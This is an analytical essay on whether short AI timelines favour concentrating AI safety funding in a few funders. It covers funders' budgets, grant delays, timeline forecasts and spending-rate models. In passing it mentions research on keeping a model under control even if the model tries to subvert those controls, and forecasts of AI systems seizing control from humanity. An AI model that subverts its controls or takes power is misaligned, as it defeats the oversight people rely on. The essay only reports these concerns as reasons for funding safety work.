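# Short AI timelines and the case for centralized funding of AI safety

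## Who decides what AI safety money supports, and what are short timelines?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, whether people misuse them, for instance to design a pathogen, or the systems act against the wishes of the people running them. AI companies and governments pay for part of this work, and charitable donors pay for much of the rest. A handful of donors give most of the charitable money.

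Many people in AI safety have short timelines, meaning that they expect transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did), or at least the full automation of AI research, within about one to five years. Some of them conclude that a few well-informed funders should quickly decide what to support, because a slower process with more decision-makers would take too long. Critics reply that short timelines leave no time to recover from funding the wrong work, and that independent funders can also act quickly.

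The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its staff's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives examples of the work it has funded over ten years. Percy Liang at Stanford created Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking ability that evaluators run before a model's release. Epoch AI publishes data on AI progress that companies have little commercial reason to produce. Redwood Research, a technical lab, works on keeping a model under control even if it tries to subvert the controls, and think tanks such as RAND study how to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Other grants pay for scholarships, courses and MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Coefficient estimated climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what donors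 gave to AI safety in 2024.

### From an idea to people at work

A grantmaker is a person who finds, investigates and recommends grants. According to Coefficient's recruiting post *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), its grantmakers fund incoming proposals, renewals for organizations they already support, and projects that do not exist yet. For the last kind, a grantmaker works out what the field is missing, recruits a founder and helps that person start. People in the field call this active grantmaking. It takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient closed one of its open calls to make room for it.

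Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the steps that follow once a grantmaker has identified a candidate for funding. The grantmaker has a first conversation, writes a short note and checks with senior staff that the idea deserves more work. The investigation that follows usually lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, though complex or multi-year grants take four to six months. The grantmaker then submits a written case to a manager and the leadership, who typically decide within one or two weeks.

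Coefficient approves grants but mostly does not pay them itself. It recommends them to a partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which does the legal checks. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, 40 days for nonprofits abroad, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient's leadership has approved have eventually gone through.

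On these figures, an ordinary grant to an American nonprofit takes roughly two to four months from the start of the investigation until the money arrives, and a grant to a foreign university takes four to six. Coefficient has since shortened its investigations, so grants in 2026 probably take less time.

That count excludes two other waits. The first comes before the investigation. When a reader of the recruiting post asked why good organizations still lacked money, its author replied that some were in a queue that staff had no time to reach. The second comes after payment, when the grantee has to hire. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's call for founders of new safety organizations, offers a first round of $200,000 to $2 million. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, that money covers 9 to 18 months in which founders develop the idea, build a team and test the approach.

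"Speed" can therefore refer to very different intervals. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports approving $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. That is fast, but the interval that matters for reducing risk runs from when someone could have noticed the need to when people are working on it, and the funder's decision is only part of it.

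### Who holds the money

Manifund, a small funder and platform for public grant proposals, keeps a running count of the field. The table gives its figures as of November 1, 2026. "Staff" is Manifund's count of people working on AI safety, in full-time equivalents.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Spends mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409M | $1B | 75 |
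| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | British and Swedish fund with over a dozen donors | no figure | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | 10 |
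| Lightcone Commons | Platform on which several funders share evaluators | $0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15M | $40M | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that makes small grants | $0 | $11M | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund of the investor Jan Beckers | no figure | $10M | 2 |
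| Manifund | Public platform with independent regrantors | $6M | $8M | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 1 |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion. Coefficient accounts for 54% of that money and 54% of the staff. Its giving has more than doubled, but its share of the funding has fallen from 72% in the 2025 column, provided that the other funders spend what Manifund expects.

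Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes where each of its figures comes from, and many are guesses. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is extrapolated from a June statement that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants; by November it had not published a list of them. Without that estimate, Coefficient's share of the 2026 money would be 62%. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for everything it supports, including animal welfare. The figure for the Tactical Opportunities Fund comes from private communication. Longview's figure is even less certain. The summer edition, *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), estimated about $350 million by doubling half a year's growth in a running total. By November, Manifund had replaced that with $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down.

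The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total is the most reliable figure for 2026 because the fund publishes its recommendations grant by grant, though even that total fell by about $1.4 million in the weeks after the announcement. Coefficient's 2025 figure is the sum of its public grant lists, which omit some grants. Coefficient itself reports $351 million for that year, but only for technical safety, security and field-building. It also says it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone. Manifund reached its figure of 75 Coefficient staff by counting 43 people on AI grantmaking teams and adding a share of the operations and communications staff.

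The rows also overlap, so the thirteen funders do not represent thirteen independent fortunes. Coefficient funds BlueDot, for instance, and Moskovitz's money supports Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Lightcone Commons. He is paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round and Tallinn is paying $34 million. Tallinn also contributes to Lightcone Commons. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a good deal of wealth tied to AI, as the OpenAI Foundation plainly does, so a crash in the value of AI companies could shrink several of these budgets at once.

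### How short are short timelines?

AI "timelines" are estimates of how long AI will take to reach some milestone, and forecasters who seem to disagree about a date have often chosen different milestones. The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses several. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers the Automated Coder, a milestone reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work, so it is close to transformative AI. The group expects it to follow soon after the Superhuman AI Researcher, because a company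 could use automated researchers to develop their own successors.

The most discussed recent forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), dated November 10, 2026. Lifland and colleagues all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. An estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, influenced them most. METR put Anthropic's current pace of AI progress at roughly double its earlier pace, though it would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues translate these figures into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a speedup by November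 below 4%.

That is a large revision based mainly on one report, and that report's range is wide. The group's methods also give different answers from similar evidence. Among the runs of its full model that match the 1.7 figure, the median is February 2027, meaning half of them reach the milestone by then. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI helps with their work gives mid-2028.

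Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, roughly AI that outdoes people at nearly everything, by 2030. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz notes that there are also many skeptics. By November 19, the press that serves American government officials was covering the subject too. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported experts' view that superintelligent AI may come as soon as 2027.

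Forecasts of this kind often change, so it is unclear how much weight a funder can put on their dates. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project shifted his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described their timelines as only slightly shorter than before, and the November jump followed. However, recent evidence counts against the common suspicion that short timelines are industry hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Company leaders had predicted progress a little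 faster than occurred, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18.

The forecasters named here differ by up to three years, and nearly all of their dates count as short. But three years is a long time for a new organization. A team that receives funding in Tailwind's first round in December 2026 and uses the full 18 months will finish in June 2028, after most of the AI Futures Project's dates and well before Patel's. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the decisive events come later.

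### What "centralized" can mean

People who call AI safety funding centralized may mean that the money, the authority to decide what it supports, or the strategy is centralized. These are often centralized together, but one can be centralized without the others.

Money can be concentrated, with a few people owning most of it, while many people decide how to spend it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has two donors behind its main round, but it also gives around 40 people, whom it calls Speculators, budgets from which they can approve quick grants. Each budget is roughly $400,000 to $500,000, for a total of about $20 million. This is a form of regranting, in which a donor gives chosen individuals a budget to grant at their own discretion. The fund's regular rounds rely on part-time recommenders, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) tells applicants that the outcome of each round varies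 with who reviews it.

Authority is concentrated when a few people choose the grants, whoever owns the money. The Astralis Foundation draws on well over a dozen donors in several countries, none of them dominant, but one team of twelve runs the fund and takes no unsolicited requests. Authority also includes the power to decide which projects get considered. None of the five largest funders in the table keeps a general application open, by Manifund's count, and those five account for 89% of the money expected in 2026. Coefficient does run open calls on particular subjects. Lightcone Commons is harder to classify because its funders keep full control of their own giving, but the platform makes it easy for them to defer to a shared group of evaluators. The more they defer, the more those evaluators decide where the money goes.

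Under a single strategy, most of the money backs one view of which work will reduce the risk. Separate funders can share such a strategy. In September 2026, Astralis and Macroscopic, which have their own donors and staff, opened a joint call worth about $10 million. Its single theme, described in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), is what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer. One research group can also attract many backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters of the same agenda in 2025, including Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A joint call or a popular grantee is a small part of what any of these funders does. But if the assumption behind such a project is wrong, its backers' errors are correlated, and having more backers does not reduce them.

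Conversely, one funder can pursue several strategies. At Coefficient, a team that Claire Zabel started in 2025 plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams, which divide the work by theme, hedge across earlier and later dates.

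## Why would short timelines favor a few informed funders?

The argument from short timelines to centralized funding has four premises. In its strongest form it runs as follows.

1. Early money is worth more than late money. Safety work takes time to produce results, so a grant that arrives shortly before transformative AI achieves less than the same grant made earlier.
2. Agreement among many people takes time. Each further reviewer, committee or round of consultation delays the grant.
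3. Only a few people have the context and private information to judge the work. Anyone else must spend months learning what these people already know, or decide without it.
4. When little time remains, the loss from delay exceeds the loss from less deliberation. A slower process may choose somewhat better, but not by enough to make up for the lost months.

Therefore, a few informed funders should quickly decide what the field's money supports.

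The third premise is more important than it seems, because without it a critic could reply that many separate funders can also decide quickly, since none of them has to wait for the others. If the premise is true, separate funders must either act in ignorance or wait until they know more, and both are bad options with two years left.

### Who holds which premise

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gave two reasons for going "bigger and faster". First, many experts, including the head of its AI safety grantmaking, now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, possibly within a few years. Second, a lot of new philanthropic money may be coming, and organizations will use it well only if they have already grown. Hiring and planning take time, so Coefficient considers money received today worth more than money received in two years.

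The expected wave of donations would favor early grants even if transformative AI were decades away. Partly for that reason, Coefficient is also expanding its giving to global health and farm animal welfare this year. Kaufman (2025) made a similar case in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*. He usually gives away half his income and was considering donating from his savings as well, because Anthropic's employees may donate billions after a stock market listing. He expects that by then the organizations he most wants to support may be short of capacity rather than money.

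The second premise is older. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient, gave an early statement of it in *Projects, People and Processes* (2017), which compared three ways for donors to delegate. Donors can judge each project their staff find, trust individuals to choose, or combine the ratings of many reviewers, as the US National Institutes of Health often does. Karnofsky believed that the last approach tends to be fairly slow, unpredictable and inconvenient for applicants, though he gave no measurements. He preferred to trust individuals because the people with the most expertise and context then lead the decision, but he admitted that it is very hard to tell whom to trust.

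In an earlier essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky advised funders to "minimize the number of people setting strategy and making decisions". His reason was that he suspected a few enormous successes account for much of what philanthropy achieves, not that small groups act faster. One of his examples is the contraceptive pill, whose crucial early research had a single funder, Katharine McCormick. He thought a compromise among many people would probably be defensible but was unlikely to be a success of that size. However, he also wrote that he would rather have individuals pursue the ideas that excite them than have everyone agree beforehand on what to pursue. That preference supports having many groups of decision-makers as well as keeping each one small.

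Coefficient's recruiting post, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, supports the third premise. It cites more than a decade of watching what grants achieved and "special funder access to private information" about grantees. Coefficient advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give, so its judgment also influences their grants.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected in the comments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund temporarily hires people, sometimes including him, who know the community but may lack years of experience in AI safety. They investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that either this works, and grantmaking is easy enough for Coefficient to do the same, or it does more harm than good and the fund should stop.

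The post's author, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, replied that some of the fund's grants look doubtful given specific information Coefficient has, and added that active grantmaking takes far more context than the grants the fund usually makes. But the author said that several people on the team had joined straight out of university or around graduate school, and that within 18 months they had all directed a lot of money and contributed to strategy.

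That reply supports a weaker premise than the argument needs. Context improves some decisions, especially about projects that do not exist yet, but capable newcomers can acquire it, and people who have it can share it. Another reader suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund why it had not fully funded particular applicants. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* wanted wealthy donors to publish their reasoning for grants so that others could follow them. Some of what funders know is presumably confidential, so neither proposal would give others all of that context.

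Cari Tuna, whose fortune Coefficient mainly spends, has said something close to the fourth premise. In an interview with Stanford University's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, she regretted a slow start on lead poisoning. Her organization identified it as a possible focus in 2019 but held back, partly to wait for more data, while lead went on doing irreversible harm to children. "Uncertainty doesn't have to mean inaction," she said. But lead poisoning is a favorable example for that argument, because nobody doubts that lead is harmful and a mistaken grant would mostly have wasted money. People in AI safety disagree about which work helps at all, and some of it could make matters worse.

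None of these people concludes that a few funders should decide for the whole field. Coefficient, which would gain the most influence from that arrangement, has publicly asked other donors to join in.

### What a delay costs

The fourth premise compares two losses, and a simple formula can put numbers on them. Suppose that a grant starts to reduce risk as soon as the funder decides, and continues to do so at a steady rate until transformative AI arrives. Let T be the number of months left, d the number of months the decision takes, and p the chance that the grant supports the right work. The value of the grant is then proportional to

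V = p × (T − d)

Now compare a decision in half a month with one in six months. Half a month is close to the 12 days of Coefficient's mathematics grant, and six months is the upper end for its complex ones. The slower process is better only if

p(slow) / p(fast) > (T − 0.5) / (T − 6)

The slower process has to be right 1.31 times as often as the faster one if 24 months are left (23.5 / 18), and 1.05 times as often if 120 months are left (119.5 / 114).

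| Months left | How many times as often the slower process must be right | Accuracy it needs if the fast process is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.92 | 96% |
| 24 | 1.31 | 65% |
| 36 | 1.18 | 59% |
| 60 | 1.10 | 55% |
| 120 | 1.05 | 52% |

Shortening the deadline from ten years to two makes the same delay about six times as harmful. If quick decisions are already good enough, longer deliberation cannot make up for the lost time. With 24 months left, for example, a fast funder who is right more than 77% of the time does better than a six-month process that never makes a mistake.

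However, the length of the delay matters as much as the deadline. With two years left, a slower process that takes three months instead of six has to be right only 1.12 times as often as the fast one. If it takes just one month longer than the fast one, the figure is 1.04. A funder who is right half the time should spend a month getting a second opinion if that raises the chance of being right to a little over 52%. So the argument holds only if plural processes are several months slower.

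The formula also leaves out several factors, not all of which favor the same side. One is the time between a decision and the start of the work. If a new team needs nine months to hire and find its direction, a fast decision leaves 14.5 months of work out of 24 and a slow one leaves nine, which raises the required ratio to 1.61. If the team needs 18 months, the slow decision leaves no time. This makes fast decisions more valuable, but it is also a reason to expand existing teams, which lose less to any delay.

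The case for deliberation is stronger if grants can do harm. In the formula, a wrong grant achieves nothing, but safety funding can do harm, for example by paying for research that speeds up AI development. If a wrong grant does half as much harm each month as a right grant does good, and the fast process is right half the time, then with 24 months left the six-month process has to be right only 55% of the time instead of 65%. If a wrong grant does as much harm as a right one does good, a process that is right half the time achieves nothing on balance, so any improvement in accuracy is worth the wait.

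The formula also doesn't fit work that takes years to become useful, because it counts every month of effort, whether or not the work is finished. If a project is useless until it has run for 30 months and only 24 months are left, nobody should fund it for the sake of that deadline, however quickly they can decide. With 34 months left, the team can finish if funders decide quickly, but not if they take six months. With 60 months left, the team can finish either way.

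Finally, a month of research in 2028 may be worth more than a month in 2026, because researchers will have better AI systems to study and to work with. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the related choice of when an AI developer should pause to let safety research catch up. In that model, waiting is better only if stronger AI makes safety research more productive and knowledge gained early also loses its relevance by the time developers need it. In one scenario, tripling the productivity of research over the period of fastest AI progress did not change the best time to start the pause. A funder who holds money back for better research tools is relying on similar conditions, although grants differ from pauses.

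### How much money can a short timeline absorb?

The delay formula compares two decisions on the same timeline. A funder also has to choose which timelines to plan for, and money may achieve less on the short ones. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this possibility in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The paper defines "leverage" as the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline turns out to be true. It compares the full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and leaves aside how likely each date is.

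To estimate the value of work against AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, Forethought multiplies how much the work lowers the probability of a takeover by how good the future would be without one. The value of that future matters because averting a takeover achieves less if some other disaster follows. Two researchers estimated it separately, each multiplying the chances that humanity avoids rule by a handful of people, avoids other catastrophes, gives power to people with good enough values, and avoids serious failures in reflecting on those values and reconciling them.

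One researcher estimated the future's value at 0.21 on the 2027 timeline and 0.27 on the 2035 timeline. The other was far more pessimistic about values and estimated 0.044 and 0.068. Both found the future more valuable on the 2035 timeline, by 29% and 54%. So if the two dates are equally likely, planning for 2027 makes sense only for someone who can reduce the risk of takeover roughly 30% to 50% more on that timeline than on the 2035 one.

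Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. If AI research becomes automated by 2027, fewer other people will have had time to work on the problem, so each of these early workers matters more. Funders probably do not meet the condition. Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars with so little time to start projects and train people. Longer timelines also make it more likely that AI progress stays gradual after AI research becomes automated, which might give funders an extended period to pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers. Forethought concludes that efforts against takeover probably have the most leverage on timelines of 2 to 10 years, with direct work mattering most toward the shorter end of that range and money toward the longer end.

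The numbers in this analysis are weak. The researchers call many of them guesses and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the 2027 future look the most valuable. The point about absorbing money is more robust, but it concerns tens of billions of dollars, and funders in the field expect to give away less than $2 billion in 2026. The first billions can go to teams that already exist. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and is on track for six times as much this year, so the field has evidently been able to absorb the money. It is much harder to tell how much good the latest grants will do.

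A funder also has to account for how likely each date is. Forethought published its note in January 2026, before the forecasters' large revision in November. If automation by 2027 is three times as likely as automation around 2035, a funder should favor the earlier date even if money would reduce only about half as much risk in that case.

Forethought's analysis therefore affects the first premise less than it may seem to. It gives no reason to delay spending, because an organization needs a smaller budget now if it is to spend a large one well in 2030. But on the shortest timelines, people who can do the work are scarcer than money, so a faster decision helps only if someone is ready to receive the grant.

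### Acting on several timelines at once

Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that funders should not bet on one date, because even people known for short timelines are very uncertain. He cites Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, as of March 2026, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year, but saw only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 until after 2050. Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038.

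Ord still wants the world to prepare for an early arrival more than the probabilities alone would suggest, because that is when it would be least prepared. But he worries that the AI safety community has gone past hedging and is betting on early dates. He gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Since he sees a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, the risk that it arrives first lowers the book's expected value by only about 20%. He guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. He wants funders in particular to think about the mix of work across the whole community.

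Forecast timelines have shortened since March, and a funder who accepts the newest forecasts should discount slow projects much more than Ord does. On Wiblin's podcast in August, Ord still favored a balanced portfolio, though he agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends treating the shift toward shorter timelines as a real signal while accepting that experts disagree for good reasons. It also warns that many preparations may not mature in time on the shortest credible timelines.

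Uncertainty about the date also makes delay less harmful. Suppose a funder considers 24 months and 120 months equally likely. The expected time for work is 71.5 months if the decision takes half a month and 66 months if it takes six. To match the faster process, the slower one has to be right only 1.08 times as often. This is much closer to the figure for ten years than to the figure for two, because the long timeline contributes most of the expected months. If the funder instead measures each grant by the share of the remaining time it covers, which weights the two timelines equally, the slower process has to be right 1.16 times as often.

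To get back to 1.31, a funder has to be confident that the deadline is close, or believe that money does so much more good on short timelines that longer ones hardly matter. Forethought's analysis weighs against the second belief. The November forecasts can reasonably make a funder confident that the deadline is close, but the argument then depends mostly on those forecasts.

Another reason to do short-timeline work first is that funders can turn to slower projects if 2028 passes without transformative AI, but they can't go back and do the urgent ones. This argument doesn't hold fully, because some slow work can't be rushed later. Forethought cites outreach to students and a safety research community in China, both of which take years to build and are worth much more if AI research becomes automated in 2035 than in 2027.

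### How fast should donors spend?

Several researchers have modeled how quickly donors should spend on AI safety, and their answers differ widely, mainly because they make different assumptions about what money is useful for. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens modeled a group of donors who invest whatever they do not spend. In his model, humanity survives if researchers complete enough safety work before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and the donors can then use their remaining money for other good things. With a median arrival date ten years away, the best plan was to spend 5% a year, or less if timelines were longer.

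That rate is surprisingly low for such a short timeline, and it depends on the value assigned to leftover money. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave that money no value, and the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, in some conditions all of it. Both versions supported faster spending on shorter timelines. But the model assumed that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so it cannot account for the time organizations need to grow.

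Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modeled a donor who instead wants to maximize the chance that AGI goes well. The donor buys research and influence over AI developers, with diminishing returns to spending in any one year. The first efforts add little to the chance of success, later ones add a lot, and the last ones add little again. With AGI expected around 2030, the best plan was to spend 25% to 35% of capital a year this decade, depending on how hard safety is. With AGI expected around 2050, it was to spend roughly 5% to 15% a year. Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending at the time was 3% or less a year.

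Assuming safety was harder raised the best spending rate from about 25% to 35% when AGI was close. When AGI was further off, it lowered the rate, because the donor did better to save until there was enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. Cook and Corlouer stress that the results depend on their guesses about the inputs, and users of their tool can enter their own.

Dickens (2026) presents a more recent model in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*. If he knew when his money would stop mattering, he would give equal amounts each year until then, because early gifts have time to compound, late gifts benefit from better information, and he is unsure which matters more. He would give 20% of his starting wealth each year if the date were five years away, and 10% if it were ten years away. If both dates were equally likely, he would follow each plan with half the money,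 giving 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five.

Dickens's model, using a full probability distribution over timelines with a median of seven years, recommends giving about 20% in the first year and less in each year after that. Shorter timelines raise the first gift. A donor who considers two-year and ten-year timelines equally likely would give 30% a year for two years and 5% a year afterwards. The model assumes equal yearly gifts within each possible timeline, so it cannot be used to determine whether early money is worth more.

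The philosopher Will MacAskill rejects the first premise for most of a large donor's money. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from July 2026, he and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss the case for waiting to spend most of it until the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. Investments in AI might grow 10 to 100 times by then. AI workers could also replace human ones, so organizations would no longer have to spend years hiring. They think the case is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that the idea could fail if philanthropists have to learn from a sequence of real-world attempts, which more AI labor can't speed up.

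MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) puts the figure at 30% to 50%. Its main argument is that most future donors already hold AI stocks, so their wealth will grow along with the saver's. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion now supplies half of a year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the $10 billion will be 1% of the trillion dollars a year that others can give by then. Manifund also argues that organizations need calendar time to find out what works and earn trust, and that by the time AI can do everything, humans may have already lost their influence.

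Manifund's example shows why it matters when other people's money arrives, though its numbers are illustrative and assume that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of the total. Both sides support spending now to prepare the field to spend more later. MacAskill thinks this is often the best use of money now, and Manifund thinks most ordinary grants do this. Much of the remaining disagreement is about values. In the comments on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, one reader noted that MacAskill sees enormous differences between the futures in which humanity survives. Someone who cares mainly about which of those futures comes about has more reason to wait than someone who cares mainly about survival.

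The first premise mostly holds for grants that help organizations grow, and short timelines strengthen it. It is weaker for the very large sums that the field could not use well before 2028.

### From speed to centralization

Dickens's earlier model and the one by Cook and Corlouer both treat all donors as a single decision-maker who controls the field's whole budget. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it means that neither model can show that one decision-maker does better than many. When donors act separately, the best spending rate for each depends on what the others do. For example, a donor who expects much more funding to arrive in 2028 should give more now, and one who thinks others are already spending too fast should give less.

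The premises about delay have a similar gap. Consensus is slow because people have to wait for one another, but independent funders do not need a consensus. If a dozen of them can each decide in half a month, T − d is the same for each of them as for a single central funder, so the central funder has no advantage in speed, and under the formula the funders differ only in how often they are right.

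Short timelines thus favor speed, but advocates of centralization still have to show that funders with concentrated authority decide faster. They also have to show that independent funders would take months longer to reach good decisions, or would choose so much worse that the field is better off without their separate judgment.

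## Does putting decisions in few hands make them faster?

Every person who has to approve a grant adds at least the time the grant waits for them to read it. Coefficient Giving has removed many of these waits. Under its older rules, when it was called Open Philanthropy, at least 90% of a program officer's grants had to be ones that Holden Karnofsky and Cari Tuna could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. Up to 10% could skip that test and go through a much shorter approval process. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it.

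Coefficient became faster by delegating, although its speed can look like a benefit of centralization. Its money still comes mainly from one fortune, but authority over ordinary grants has moved down toward the staff who know the most about each one.

A single funder also avoids the delay that comes from funders waiting for each other. Suppose three funders each offer a third of a new organization's budget on the condition that the other two pay as well. If each has a 70% chance of deciding within a month, independently of the others, the chance that all three decide within the month is 34%. A funder that can pay the whole budget spares the applicant this wait. Several smaller funders would too, if the first to decide paid enough for the team to start.

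Funders also decide faster when they already know the grantee. An investigation at Open Philanthropy could take a week or less if the grant was small or urgent, or if the staff knew the organization well. Coefficient Giving sometimes skips the first internal review when it renews a grant, unless the new grant is much larger. A new funder would first have to learn what Coefficient already knows about the organization. However, any funder gains this advantage by funding the same organization twice, and it does little to speed up grants to founders whom nobody has funded before.

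One large grant also takes less work than a hundred small ones. A reader of *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* pointed out that a funder's legal and operating costs rise roughly with the number of grants, whatever their size. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025 through more than 200 grants. In 2026, Coefficient approved a single grant of $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Small funders could raise that much only by pooling their money, which would take some of the bargaining described above.

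### One office has one queue

These savings shorten the time a decision takes once someone starts working on it. But if most proposals go to the same office, they first have to wait their turn. Suppose the office can investigate 40 proposals a month and receives 50. The backlog grows by ten a month and reaches 120 after a year. At 40 a month, a proposal arriving at that point waits three months before anyone opens it, and one arriving a year later waits six.

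The investigation and decision may still take only two weeks, but with a three-month wait in the backlog, the applicant waits as long as they would for a committee that has no backlog and takes three and a half months to decide. If transformative AI is 24 months away, the three-month wait reduces the grant's value by about 13% under the delay formula.

A funder's fastest grants are a poor guide to its typical wait, because an office with a backlog can still be very fast for some applicants. Suppose 20 of the 50 monthly proposals come from people the funder is eager to support. If the staff investigate those immediately, they have time for only 20 of the other 30. The backlog still reaches 120 after a year, but it now consists entirely of ordinary applicants, and a new ordinary applicant waits six months.

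Additional funders shorten the queue if they bring additional evaluators, or if some of them have time to spare while the main office is busy. If the office just splits in two, and each half gets half the staff and half the proposals, both still have a three-month wait after a year. If every applicant applies to both, and neither takes account of the other's work, each office receives 50 proposals a month and can investigate 20, so the wait after a year is 18 months. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, doubts in his letter that regranting necessarily saves much effort, because it can simply move grantmakers from Coefficient's payroll to a grantee's.

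The office could also deal with the backlog by hiring more people, rejecting more proposals unread, or investigating each one less thoroughly. Cutting the time per investigation by a fifth would raise its capacity from 40 to 50 and stop the backlog from growing, though the existing 120 proposals would remain. When one funder dominates a field, its choice among these options largely determines how long everyone waits.

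### How much faster has Coefficient become?

Coefficient has used several of these options. In early 2025, its technical safety team published a detailed call for proposals and changed the approval process for those proposals so it could move faster. That year the team gave more than three times the $46 million it had given in 2024. By March 2026, other teams were considering something similar, and Coefficient was introducing shorter investigations and approvals for lower-risk grants.

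It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the new approval process. The call itself attracted proposals, and Berger notes in his letter that more capable AI models had made experimental safety work more tractable. The increase is also measured against a year he considered slow.

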